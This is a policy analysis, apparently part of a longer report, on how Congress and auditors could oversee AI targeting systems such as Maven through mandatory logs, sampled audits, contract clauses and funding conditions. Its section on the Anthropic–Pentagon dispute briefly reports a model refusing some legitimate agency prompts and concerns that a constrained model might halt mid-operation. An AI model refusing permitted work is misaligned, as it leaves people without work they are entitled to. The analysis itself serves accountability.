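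A US document is classified at the level of its most sensitive part. One line from an intercepted call can make the whole record top secret, including details that would tell an enemy almost nothing, such as how long the operator had the image open. The software could mark each field separately and produce a copy without the sensitive ones. This is much easier to build in at the start than to do by hand after a strike. It works better for single records than for an archive, because harmless fields can become sensitive when many records are combined. For example, a year of approval times would show when a headquarters was short of staff.

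Officials can also use secrecy to hide mistakes. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, forbids them from classifying information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely enforce that rule, because they would have to see the record to know that someone had broken it.

### Compartments

Even a top-secret clearance does not entitle an auditor to see every record at that level. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive work in special access programmes, each with its own list of admitted people, and intelligence agencies protect their sources in similar compartments. The auditor needs separate admission to each programme or compartment.

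One nomination can involve several compartments because Maven combines many data sources. Suppose a record uses three compartments and an auditor has access to 80 per cent of all compartments. If the auditor's access is unrelated to which compartments the record uses, the auditor can read the complete record only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Otherwise, the auditor may be unable to see the field that explains a mistake.

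Auditors have struggled with these programmes for decades. *Special Access Programs* (1988), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Pentagon could not determine how many such programmes it had, and that officials had cited the sensitivity of programmes without showing that normal security was inadequate. A 1989 follow-up with the same title described trouble getting audit staff admitted in time. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) reported that oversight had increased by the early 1990s, after years of complaints in Congress that the Pentagon was refusing to provide information.

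Disputes over access arise even inside the department. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that the civilian office overseeing weapons purchases for special operations disagreed with Special Operations Command about which programmes and meetings the office's staff could access. The Pentagon accepted GAO's three recommendations for improving that oversight. An auditor from outside the department can expect at least as much resistance.

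For the most secret programmes, the Secretary of Defense can waive the usual reports to Congress and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee, eight people in all. If the Pentagon moved a targeting model into such a programme, those eight might be the only people told its error rate. A mandate should state that the recording duty continues after such a move, and that cleared auditors must still be able to check the programme's figures.

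### Trade secrets

An inspector with every clearance can still encounter a company's trade secrets. Vendors protect a model's weights (numbers set during training), its training data and often their own test results, because competitors could use them. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime.

Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4656, requires procedures to protect proprietary information in contractors' incident reports. Under the bill, nothing in the reporting section waives "any applicable privilege or legal protection". A contractor could cite those words to justify omitting the details that explain a fault.

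Companies have reason to worry about exposing trade secrets, because many of the experts who could examine a detector work for competitors or may soon do so. But little of the truck's record is a trade secret, since the label, the on-screen warnings and the operator's clicks all come from the military's use of the product. An inspector can also test a model by sending it images, without copying the weights.

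Training data is a harder case because examining it may be the only way to learn why a detector confuses tankers with launchers. An inspector could read it on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Congress could also declare that error rates measured by the government are never a vendor's trade secret. Whether the government can obtain the underlying data at all depends mostly on the contract's data-rights clauses.

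### Who could inspect

The table compares five candidates.

| Inspector | Access to targeting records | Independence | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's inspector general | Broad, but the Secretary can halt an audit | The President can dismiss the head | Large, but covers the whole department |
| GAO | Most records, but it cannot compel disclosure of intelligence | Works for Congress | Large, but few had intelligence clearances in 2008 |
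| Director of operational test and evaluation | Test data, not wartime strikes | Reports to the Secretary and Congress | 45 civilian posts |
| Congressional committees | What the Pentagon provides or they subpoena | Outside the Pentagon, but partisan | Small |
| New outside body | Whatever Congress grants | Depends on who appoints and removes its members | None yet |

The inspector general already reviews classified programmes. But under title 5 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense controls any audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Nearly every targeting record contains some of this information. After determining that national security requires it, the Secretary can forbid the inspector general to begin or finish the audit, see the information or issue a subpoena.

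If the Secretary stops an audit, the inspector general has 30 days to tell the congressional committees, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to give them reasons. Congress could therefore wait 60 days for an explanation, while the 13,000 strikes on Iran that Maven supported took only 38 days. The statute also gives the committees no power to overrule the decision. Strikes that are over are no longer operational plans, so a drafter could limit the Secretary to postponing audits of them for 30 days at a time, with notice to Congress the same week.

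The President can also remove the inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the incumbent and more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Even so, in December 2025 the office published its finding that Secretary Pete Hegseth had created a risk to US forces by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app.

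How much the public learns from the DoD Inspector General varies. A redacted evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office showed that two directives defining the office's responsibilities were still drafts in June 2024. For *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1* (2025), the Inspector General published only the title and a notice that no redacted version exists. A Freedom of Information Act request can sometimes get more. *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program*, a page on The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, records an April 2019 request that produced a redacted copy of a classified report within four months.

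GAO's auditors work for Congress, so the Secretary cannot order them to stop an audit. However, *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that GAO has no legal power to compel agencies to disclose intelligence information. In 2008 about 1,000 GAO analysts held top-secret clearances, but only 73 were cleared for intelligence. GAO told Congress in 2001 that the CIA sometimes provided what it asked for, sometimes attached restrictions and sometimes provided nothing. Defence intelligence agencies have been somewhat more cooperative, according to FAS.

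A Pentagon directive from the Obama years allowed GAO staff into special access programmes only if the department's special access office agreed, after consulting the leaders of a defence or intelligence committee (FAS's *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs*). The department under audit could therefore refuse them.

GAO can still learn much without strike records. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each. Four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The ten answers cannot represent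 all 378 uses, and because the survey covered safeguards, it does not measure how often the systems are wrong.

The director of operational test and evaluation has a legal right to any department records needed for testing, but Congress would have to extend the director's role to cover strikes. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and that the number later rose to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the same later figures, but its breakdown adds up to 89 posts before the cut, a difference that neither source explains.

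In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and promised more efficient armed forces. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter complaining that the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the decision.

GAO reports that the number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They had also lost secure workspace, which made classified work harder. In this condition, the office could set standards for AI logs but could not inspect thousands of strikes.

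The Pentagon's AI office is a poor choice because it manages Maven. Since August 2025 it has also reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. It has little capacity for oversight because the office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

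Congress is better at acting on an audit than at conducting one. Its members control funding and do not need security clearances. But its committees have small staffs, who do need clearances, and the majority party decides which inquiries go ahead.

Congress could also create an outside body to inspect these records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency with cleared staff, published a detailed account of a classified surveillance programme in 2014. Such a body can therefore inform the public without harming the programme it reviews. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose inspectors examine how intelligence agencies use surveillance. A similar office for targeting would need years to recruit and clear its staff.

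In the near term, Congress would do best to divide the work between the inspector general and GAO. The inspector general has the access to investigate individual strikes. GAO is better placed to check the error rates, because the head of the department that produced them cannot stop its review. To do this, GAO needs a statutory right to the logs, at least to a version that omits intelligence sources. Neither of the main Senate bills mentions GAO or the inspector general. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would make systems auditable by "relevant personnel of the Department with the necessary clearance level", which excludes everyone who works for Congress.

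### Resident auditors and random samples

If records cannot safely leave a headquarters, auditors can inspect them there. The US nuclear regulator has long stationed resident inspectors at power plants, rotating them after some years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. A resident auditor for targeting would have access to every compartment the local system uses and would report to GAO or the inspector general, not to the commander. Stationing two at each combatant command would require fewer than 30 people.

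Auditors could not read every record, but they could draw random samples. If 2 per cent of strike records contain a serious problem, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^150). At eight hours a record, four auditors would need seven or eight weeks to review the sample. The sample hardly needs to grow if the force carries out 13,000 strikes instead of 1,300.

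Random samples often miss rare disasters. If one strike in 1,000 has a serious problem, a sample of 150 will probably include none of them. In a sample of 150 from 13,000 strikes, any particular strike, such as the one on the school in Minab, would have about a 1 per cent chance of selection. Auditors should therefore also inspect the record of every strike that leads to a credible report of civilian harm.

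The unit must not know in advance which records the auditors will choose, or it could alter them. A cryptographic commitment lets auditors detect later changes. The unit adds a long random number to each record, computes a fingerprint of the two together, and gives only the fingerprint to an outside office. If the unit fingerprinted the record alone, an outsider could guess its contents. For a record that could take only 1,000 forms, a computer could fingerprint all of them in under a second and find the match. When an auditor later opens the record, the unit supplies the random number, and the auditor checks that the record and number still produce the fingerprint the office holds.

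The unit can publish one fingerprint instead of thousands by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that one record was among 13,000, the unit needs to supply only 14 intermediate fingerprints, about 450 bytes in all, which reveal nothing about the contents of the other records. After the unit has published the final fingerprint, a public lottery draw can decide which records the auditors open.

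A commitment proves that a record existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since. Like the hash chains that protect a log, it cannot show that the record was true or that the set of records was complete. A resident auditor can check for missing records by comparing the number of strikes with the number of bombs and missiles that units drew from their stores.

### One statistic at three levels

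An audit of this kind can produce statistics for the public without exposing the records. Suppose auditors take a random sample of 200 target nominations that one command approved in a quarter and check them against intelligence that the software did not use. They find that 144 were right and 32 were wrong, and they cannot settle the other 24. The table shows how the Pentagon could report this hypothetical result.

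| Level | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | Cleared auditors and the units that use the software | All 200 cases with images, scores and sources; 17 of the 32 errors were tankers filmed at dusk by one type of drone |
| Classified annex | Defence committees and their cleared staff | 32 wrong and 24 unresolved; version 7.2 wrong in 10 of 100 cases, version 7.3 in 22 of 100 |
| Public summary | Everyone | 200 checked; 10–20 per cent wrong; 10–20 per cent unresolved |

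The exact public figures would be 16 and 12 per cent, but the summary gives ranges. Congress would set these in advance (for example, below 5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–40 and above 40 per cent) so that officials could not choose flattering ones later. From the summary, an enemy would learn that the software makes mistakes but not that it does worse at dusk, and officials could no longer tell the public that errors are negligible.

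The ranges don't show that the error rate doubled with the new version, which is the most urgent finding. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 50 comparisons. The committees would see the increase in the annex. If every unit then switched to version 7.3 and the rate stayed at 22 per cent, the next public summary would move up to the 20–40 range. But a rise from 11 to 19 per cent would never show, so the summary should also state whether errors had increased by more than chance would explain.

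The sample size can also reveal secrets. If auditors always checked 10 per cent of approvals, a reader could work out how many targets the command had approved. A fixed sample of 200 avoids this. The Pentagon also has to avoid publishing exact totals both with and without one command, because anyone could subtract one from the other to find that command's total.

The main risk with classified annexes is that too much ends up in them. For years the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction published the size and casualties of the Afghan security forces. In 2017, when the war was going badly, the US command in Afghanistan classified much of this information, and the inspector general moved those figures to an annex. Unclassified material can also be withheld. The Pentagon testing office left details on some weapons out of the public edition of its annual report for 2021 and included them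 in a restricted edition, labelling them "controlled unclassified information".

The HALO Act does not state whether its reports to Congress should be public or classified, so the Pentagon could classify them entirely. Many defence laws require an unclassified report that "may include a classified annex". A targeting mandate should use that wording and list the figures that must appear in the public part. The law could require the Secretary to give a written reason and an expiry date for withholding any of them.

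### The military's objections

Officers worry first that an enemy will use what auditors publish. Detailed or recent figures do carry that risk. If the public summary had mentioned dusk, enemy crews would have started moving their launchers at dusk. Broad ranges published a quarter or two late give an enemy little to act on. Cleared auditors pose a smaller risk, but each additional person with access could leak or become a target for foreign spies. Having auditors read the records on site and leaving intelligence sources out of GAO's copy would reduce that risk.

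A second objection is that commanders who expect an inspector will hesitate. An officer might wait for one more image, and the launcher might fire in the meantime. There is little direct evidence from war, but police body cameras offer a comparison. In a randomised trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock found no detectable effect of the cameras on the use of force or on civilian complaints. This is somewhat reassuring about hesitation, but it also suggests that recording people does not by itself make them more careful. Soldiers face different dangers from police, so the Pentagon should measure the effect by comparing how long reviewers take, and how many real targets they reject, before and after the audits begin.

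Commanders may also write less down. Automatic logs limit this for anything done in the software, but commanders can still discuss the reasons for a decision by phone or private message. In the Signal case, some messages had been set to delete automatically, and investigators had to rely partly on the copy published by The Atlantic.

In a worse case, in 2016, Britain's special forces headquarters permanently deleted an unknown amount of data from a server that military police had asked it to preserve. The police were investigating whether special forces had unlawfully killed Afghans. A fingerprint held elsewhere could have proved that records were missing, though it could not have restored them. Auditors can also treat an approval with no supporting evidence as a failure, so that a unit gains nothing by leaving out its reasons.

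The most strongly felt objection is that lawyers will use the records against soldiers. British veterans point to the Iraq Historic Allegations Team, which examined claims of abuse from more than 3,000 people. The government closed it in 2017 after some soldiers had spent years under investigation, and it led to no prosecutions. Some of the claims came through a lawyer who was later struck off for dishonesty. Targeting logs would give future investigators far more material, including the name of the user and the time of every click.

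Fear of punishment in the United States is greater than past cases justify, since the Vincennes and Kabul cases ended without any. Fear can still change how people behave, so the rules should separate statistics from investigations. Auditors who measure error rates need to know that the same operator approved nine wrong targets, but they can identify the operator by an ID number instead of a name. Only an investigator with specific grounds to suspect a crime would be able to match the number to the name.

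Congress should not go further and make the logs inadmissible in court, because soldiers may need them for their defence. If a junior analyst faced charges over a 20-second approval like those reported for Lavender, the analyst could use the logs to show that every colleague on the shift worked at the same pace, which would direct attention to whoever set that pace.

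## Enforcing the duty through contracts and funding

An auditor can read a targeting log only if the software keeps one and the government can obtain it. Companies make most of this software, so a logging law has to impose requirements on them, which in the United States usually means putting a clause in their contracts. Those contracts don't bind the commanders who use the software, so Congress needs other tools to bind them, such as military regulations and conditions on funding.

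### One requirement from statute to renewal

If Congress required targeting software to record what its reviewers saw, the record in the tanker case would show a label but no confidence score. The requirement would have to pass through several stages before it affected a product, and it could weaken at each one.

The statute binds the Secretary of Defense, so a company has no duty until the Pentagon puts one in its contract, normally through a standard clause in the DFARS, the defence supplement to the general purchasing rules (the FAR). Writing such a clause can take years. In January 2013 Congress told the Pentagon to make certain contractors report break-ins to their networks, and the rule appeared in August 2015. The Pentagon can move faster by issuing a class deviation, a memo in which it tells contracting officers to depart from the regulation at once. Either way, a clause is safer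 from removal if a statute requires it, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR to remove much of what statutes don't require.

The next step is the solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. If the programme office asks only for "audit logging", a company can offer ordinary server logs, which show who signed in but not what was on the screen. The office also needs to list the records among the data the company must deliver, or the Pentagon may have to buy them separately later.

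Before accepting the software, testers could display 300 target nominations with known labels, scores and warnings, then compare what each screen showed with what the log recorded. They should repeat some of the test with the network down. This is the government's best chance to refuse the product, because under the standard clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud. An obvious lack of confidence scores in the log is not a hidden defect, so the Pentagon might have to pay to add them later.

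After acceptance, the contract can allow the Pentagon to withhold part of each payment if records go missing. The Pentagon has more power at renewal, because many contracts run for a year with options to extend, and a contracting officer has to check that the company's performance was acceptable before using an option. Missing logs will count against the company only if someone has recorded the gap in its file.

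Programme offices get uneven guidance on this work. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the guidance for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They worked through the planning phase for two hypothetical programmes, one that recommends targets from imagery, radar and intercepted signals and one that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance in each of five areas as explicit, partial or absent.

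For the targeting programme, the guidance was explicit only on testing. It only partly covered data rights, security and traceability, maintenance after fielding, and human oversight. The same guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, so the gaps seem specific to AI rather than common to all software procurement. The gap in traceability matters most for a logging mandate. No document clearly requires a record linking each software release to the data, model weights and settings behind it. Without that record, the office may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a hacked program, poisoned data or a supplier's component.

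One analyst assigned all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. The study also covers only what is in the guidance, and a skilled office might do more. The maintenance rating, however, may be too generous. Lugo and Davis give credit for a White House budget office memo, M-25-22, which supports contract terms on monitoring, independent evaluation and the standards a new version must meet. That memo exempts national security systems, a category that includes systems for commanding military forces, so the Pentagon probably wouldn't have to follow it when buying targeting software.

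They propose a separate procurement route for AI programmes, with compulsory planning documents that define, for example, when a drop in performance requires retraining or a return to an earlier version. A standard clause would achieve part of this with less paperwork, because a contracting officer can insert it without AI expertise.

### A model clause

A clause for software that finds, ranks or recommends targets could read as follows.

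1. **Records.** The Contractor shall ensure that the system automatically creates the records listed in Attachment A for every target nomination.
2. **Ownership.** Records created through the Government's use of the system are Government data, whoever paid to develop the system. The Contractor shall deliver any that it holds every month, and within 24 hours of a request, in the format in Attachment A and at no extra charge.
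3. **Updates.** The Contractor shall not reduce logging without written approval and shall test it before releasing any update.
4. **Failures.** The Contractor shall report any loss of records, and any fault likely to cause misidentified targets, within 72 hours of discovering it. A report is not in itself evidence of a breach.
5. **Certification.** With each invoice, the Contractor shall certify that logging worked throughout the billing period, except for any gaps it lists.
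6. **Payment.** The Government shall withhold 10 per cent of each invoice while a logging failure within the Contractor's control remains uncorrected.
7. **Subcontractors.** The Contractor shall include this clause in every subcontract for a component that affects nominations, including commercial products.

Attachment A would list the fields, such as the model version and what the reviewer saw. Keeping the list out of the clause would let the Pentagon revise it for new kinds of software without rewriting the DFARS. But a hurried office could attach a nearly empty list, so the statute should require a minimum set of fields.

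The third paragraph is included because the acceptance test covers only the first version. The fourth calls for reports of faults rather than individual mistakes, because the company may never learn of individual mistakes.

The certification exposes a company to penalties for a false statement, and the exception for listed gaps lets an honest company safely admit a problem. The sixth paragraph uses "shall" because, if withholding were optional, a programme manager who needed next month's update would be tempted to let the failure pass. The words "within the Contractor's control" protect the company when an enemy jams a link or a unit unplugs a server.

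Companies will object that every clause adds cost, and small software firms do cite the length of defence contracts as a reason to avoid them. The objection is fair for certification, which requires someone to check the logs each month, but weaker for logging, which most companies already need to find their own bugs.

### Gillibrand's reporting clause

Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4656, would quickly put a reporting clause in contracts. If it became law on 1 January, new contracts would need the clause from 31 January and existing ones by 1 April. The Pentagon's guidance on what companies should report would be due on 1 April, and the revised DFARS on 30 June. For five months, contracting officers would have to write the clause without a regulation to copy, and for the first two months they might have no guidance either. A class deviation with one standard text would keep them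 from producing dozens of versions. Gillibrand could also put the text in the bill.

Adding the clause to existing contracts may be harder than the deadline suggests. The standard terms for commercial purchases allow changes only if both sides agree, so a company could ask for money in return. The Pentagon's best leverage is that it can decline to place the next order.

The larger problem is that Section 5 binds only companies that develop or provide a "frontier" model, which the bill defines as a general-purpose or other large-scale model that the Secretary has designated as significant for national security. The bill sets no deadline for designating models, and no company has to report until the Secretary designates one. The maker of an image detector that recognises launchers would probably never have to report.

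The scope also makes reporting inconsistent for the same kind of product. Once a company counts as a frontier supplier, it must report incidents involving any AI it provides. A company that sold the Pentagon a large language model and a launcher detector would have to report incidents involving either one, while a competitor that sold only the detector would not have to report any.

A narrow scope suits the incidents Gillibrand mainly had in mind, such as the theft of a powerful model, but not targeting errors, because even a detector small enough to run on a drone can pick out the wrong truck. Binding every company that supplies software for the bill's "high-consequence" applications, which include target recommendation, would cover those errors too.

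Logging appears only in section 3, as a condition of senior approval, so section 5 doesn't require companies to build logs. If the programme office forgets to ask the company for logging, the approving official will discover the omission after the Pentagon has paid for the software. Section 5 also sets no penalty for a company that fails to report, which leaves the Pentagon with the ordinary remedies for breach of contract.

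### Agreements that a clause can miss

Other transaction agreements lie outside most of the FAR, and the DFARS does not apply to them automatically. Companies new to defence often prefer them, and the Pentagon used one for its $200 million deal with OpenAI in 2025. A successful prototype agreement can lead to production without a new competition, so a small trial without logs can grow into a system that every command uses. Gillibrand's bill handles these agreements well, because its definition of a covered contract includes any "other agreement". There is also a precedent, since Congress already requires most prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to let GAO, its audit office, examine the company's records.

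Since 1994 the law has presumed that new procurement rules do not apply to commercial products. The presumption does not hold if a rule carries civil or criminal penalties or expressly overrides it, or if the Pentagon's acquisition chief decides in writing that an exemption would not be in the department's interest. S. 4656 has no penalties and no override. Its order to put the clause in "any covered contract" suggests that Gillibrand wants commercial contracts covered, but a company's lawyer could argue otherwise. Adding a one-sentence override to the bill would settle the matter, and a House proposal to limit the clauses in commercial contracts makes that addition more necessary.

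With a software subscription, there may be no single delivery for testers to accept or reject, because the company can replace a version weeks after they test it. The contract should therefore treat each new version as a delivery with its own short test. When the subscription ends, the buyer may also lose access to logs on the company's servers, so the model clause calls for monthly delivery of the logs.

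The government has no direct contract with a subcontractor. Palantir, for example, can report a fault in another company's model inside Maven only if Palantir knows about the fault. Section 5 of S. 4656 does not require a company to extend the reporting duty to its subcontractors. A subcontract might fall within the bill's definition of a covered contract, but the Secretary cannot insert a clause into an agreement between two companies.

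### Who owns the logs

Defence contracts divide rights in software mainly by who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it can usually do what it likes with the software. If the company paid, the government gets much narrower rights, and for commercial software it generally gets the same licence as other customers. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, which uses Project Maven as an example, calls the Pentagon's strategies for acquiring such rights in AI "conflicted".

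These categories suit manuals, drawings and code, but a targeting log is none of these, since soldiers create it by using the product. A company could argue that the log is part of its software, or that its format reveals how the software works. Marine Corps officials have said that the department owns the data in Maven, but they may have meant only the input imagery, not the record of what the software did with it.

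The Pentagon's standard clause for cloud services offers a better model. It covers "Government-related data", meaning information that a contractor creates or obtains by storing or processing the government's own data. The contractor must hand over this data in the format the contract specifies and give the government access for audits and investigations. The contractor may not use the data for its own purposes. A log of nominations fits this description closely, wherever the software runs. Congress could apply the same rule to all targeting software, so that the government's rights to the logs would no longer depend on who paid for development.

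Another standard clause may help when a contract lacks such terms. For up to three years after final acceptance, it lets the Pentagon order technical data or software generated under the contract. Lawyers might dispute whether a log counts as technical data, and the company only has to supply what it has kept.

Owning the log also gives the Pentagon something to trade. Reviewers' corrections are valuable for training the next model, so a company might charge less in return for a cleared copy of some records. The Pentagon can let the company train on that copy while keeping ownership of the log.

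### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contract terms control what a company delivers more effectively than how the customer uses it. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, illustrates the difference.

Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these terms as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. A safeguard in the government version gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. It also could not change a model or shut it down after delivery. The company would have learned that an officer had broken the terms only if someone told it.

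Training gives a company more influence than a contract does, because a model can be trained to refuse requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. Refusals take effect even if no one reads the logs, but they can also block legitimate work, which is a serious drawback in a military operation.

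The dispute began when the Pentagon asked for broader terms. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" provision for every department contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth argued that a supplier should have no veto over military operations.

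On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Two courts have since disagreed about the designation, which Hegseth had based on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck it down under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained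 model might shut down during an operation. That concern applies to limits built into a model, but much less to contract terms, which cannot stop software from running.

The appeals ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the request.

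The "any lawful use" provision is less of an obstacle to a logging mandate than it may seem. A contract term that requires logging does not forbid any operation, so it gives the company no veto. If Congress required targeting software to keep records, using the software without them would be unlawful. The provision therefore overrides limits in a company's terms of use but not limits set by statute.

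The dispute could still make companies less willing to report problems. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its product was unsuitable for a certain use, and the Pentagon later declared the company a security risk. The government's defenders can argue that Anthropic also insisted on contract terms and criticised the Pentagon in public, unlike a company that only reports an incident, but a supplier's lawyer may not want to rely on that distinction. Congress could bar the Pentagon from excluding a company for reporting an incident in good faith.

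The Pentagon also had the milder option of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes. Judge Lin likewise wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

### Penalties for companies

The table compares five ways of enforcing a logging duty. The first four affect the company, and the last affects the Pentagon.

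| Sanction | Works best when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld payment | The company can fix the fault and bills regularly | The Pentagon has paid in advance |
| Termination | Another product is ready | Every command depends on the software |
| Suspension or debarment | The company has hidden failures or lied | The failure is an honest mistake |
| False Claims Act | The company knowingly certified something false | The Pentagon knew and paid anyway |
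| Blocked funds | The Pentagon itself is delaying | Congress won't risk a shortage during a war |

Withholding part of a payment is the most useful remedy for everyday failures because it is mild enough for officials to use in practice. On a $12 million-a-year contract billed monthly, a 10 per cent withholding would keep $100,000 a month from the company until it repairs the log. A 2011 law already lets the Pentagon withhold up to 10 per cent of certain payments when a contractor's accounting or other business systems have serious faults.

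If the Pentagon ends a contract for its own convenience, it pays for the work done so far and some of the costs of stopping. If it ends the contract because the company failed to perform, it can usually charge the company the extra cost of a replacement. In either case, removing software that many units use takes time. When the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products, it gave its own organisations 180 days to remove them. With the same deadline, a unit could keep using software that keeps no logs for six months after the termination. The threat of termination is more believable if the contract requires a plan for moving to another supplier.

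Suspension and debarment shut a company out of new federal contracts. A suspension is temporary, usually during an investigation, and a debarment generally lasts up to three years. Existing contracts normally continue, so a debarred supplier's targeting software could stay in service. Officials may use either measure to protect the government but not to punish, and the company gets notice and a chance to respond. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the supply-chain law Hegseth used lacks the usual procedures.

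The False Claims Act punishes companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a manager can't escape liability by avoiding the logs before signing. The company owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, which was between about $14,000 and $29,000 in 2025. If 12 monthly invoices carried false certificates and the missing logs made the software worth $2 million less, the company would owe $6 million plus up to about $340,000 in penalties. Employees who sue on the government's behalf can receive a share, which gives them a reason to come forward. The Act also covers other transaction agreements, because it applies to false claims for federal money under any type of agreement.

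A cybersecurity case shows how this could work. In 2021 MORSECORP, a defence technology company, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was minus 142, but according to the Justice Department it did not update the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, although nobody had to prove that hackers had stolen anything. A company that falsely certified its targeting logs could likewise be liable even if no strike had gone wrong.

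However, the false statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that paying a company despite knowing it is breaking a requirement is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A programme office that tolerates missing logs for a year could therefore ruin a later case. Compulsory withholding also helps prove materiality, because it shows that the government does not pay in full for software without logs.

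### Duties for commanders and the Pentagon

None of these penalties applies to commanders. If a unit switches off the logger to speed up a slow system, or approves its strikes by telephone, the company has still met its obligations under the contract and may not find out what the unit did.

Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members who violate a lawful general order or regulation can face a court martial. Congress could require the Secretary to issue such a regulation, forbidding anyone to disable targeting logs or to approve a nomination outside the system without recording it afterwards. S. 4656 requires whatever "regulations, guidance, and instructions" the Secretary needs to carry it out, but it does not require a regulation that service members can be punished for violating.

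Software can make such an order easier to follow. It could display a nomination only after opening a record, and store the record on the device when the network is down. But a full disk could then stop a crew from defending itself, so the design needs an emergency override. The regulation should require the unit to report each use of the override within a day.

The Secretary may also fail to act, in which case Congress can block money until the Secretary certifies that a system keeps the required records. The size of the block determines when the programme runs short. Suppose a targeting programme has $240 million for the year and spends $20 million a month. If Congress blocks a quarter of the money, the programme can run for nine months before the rest runs out. Blocking half would cut this to six months. Congress could keep up the pressure all year by releasing a quarter of the money at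 a time and requiring a new certificate for each release.

Withholding the programme's own funding may hurt troops who had no say in the delay. Congress took a better approach in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on alleged drug boats. The same method could apply to targeting logs, putting pressure on the officials who control the records without taking software away from any unit.

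A Secretary determined to avoid scrutiny could certify that a system keeps "appropriate" logs, and the False Claims Act does not apply to a Secretary who misleads Congress. The law should therefore list what the certificate must state, such as the share of target nominations in the past quarter with complete records, and require GAO to check a sample.

Adam Schiff's HALO Act, also in the U.S. Senate, goes further and orders the Pentagon to stop using weapons that do not comply. Section 11 requires the Secretary to tell Congress whether each covered weapon in use meets the act's rules on design, testing and prohibited uses. If the Secretary cannot attest that a weapon complies, the Pentagon must "immediately cease all use" of it. At the same time, the Secretary must send Congress a plan that includes any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation".

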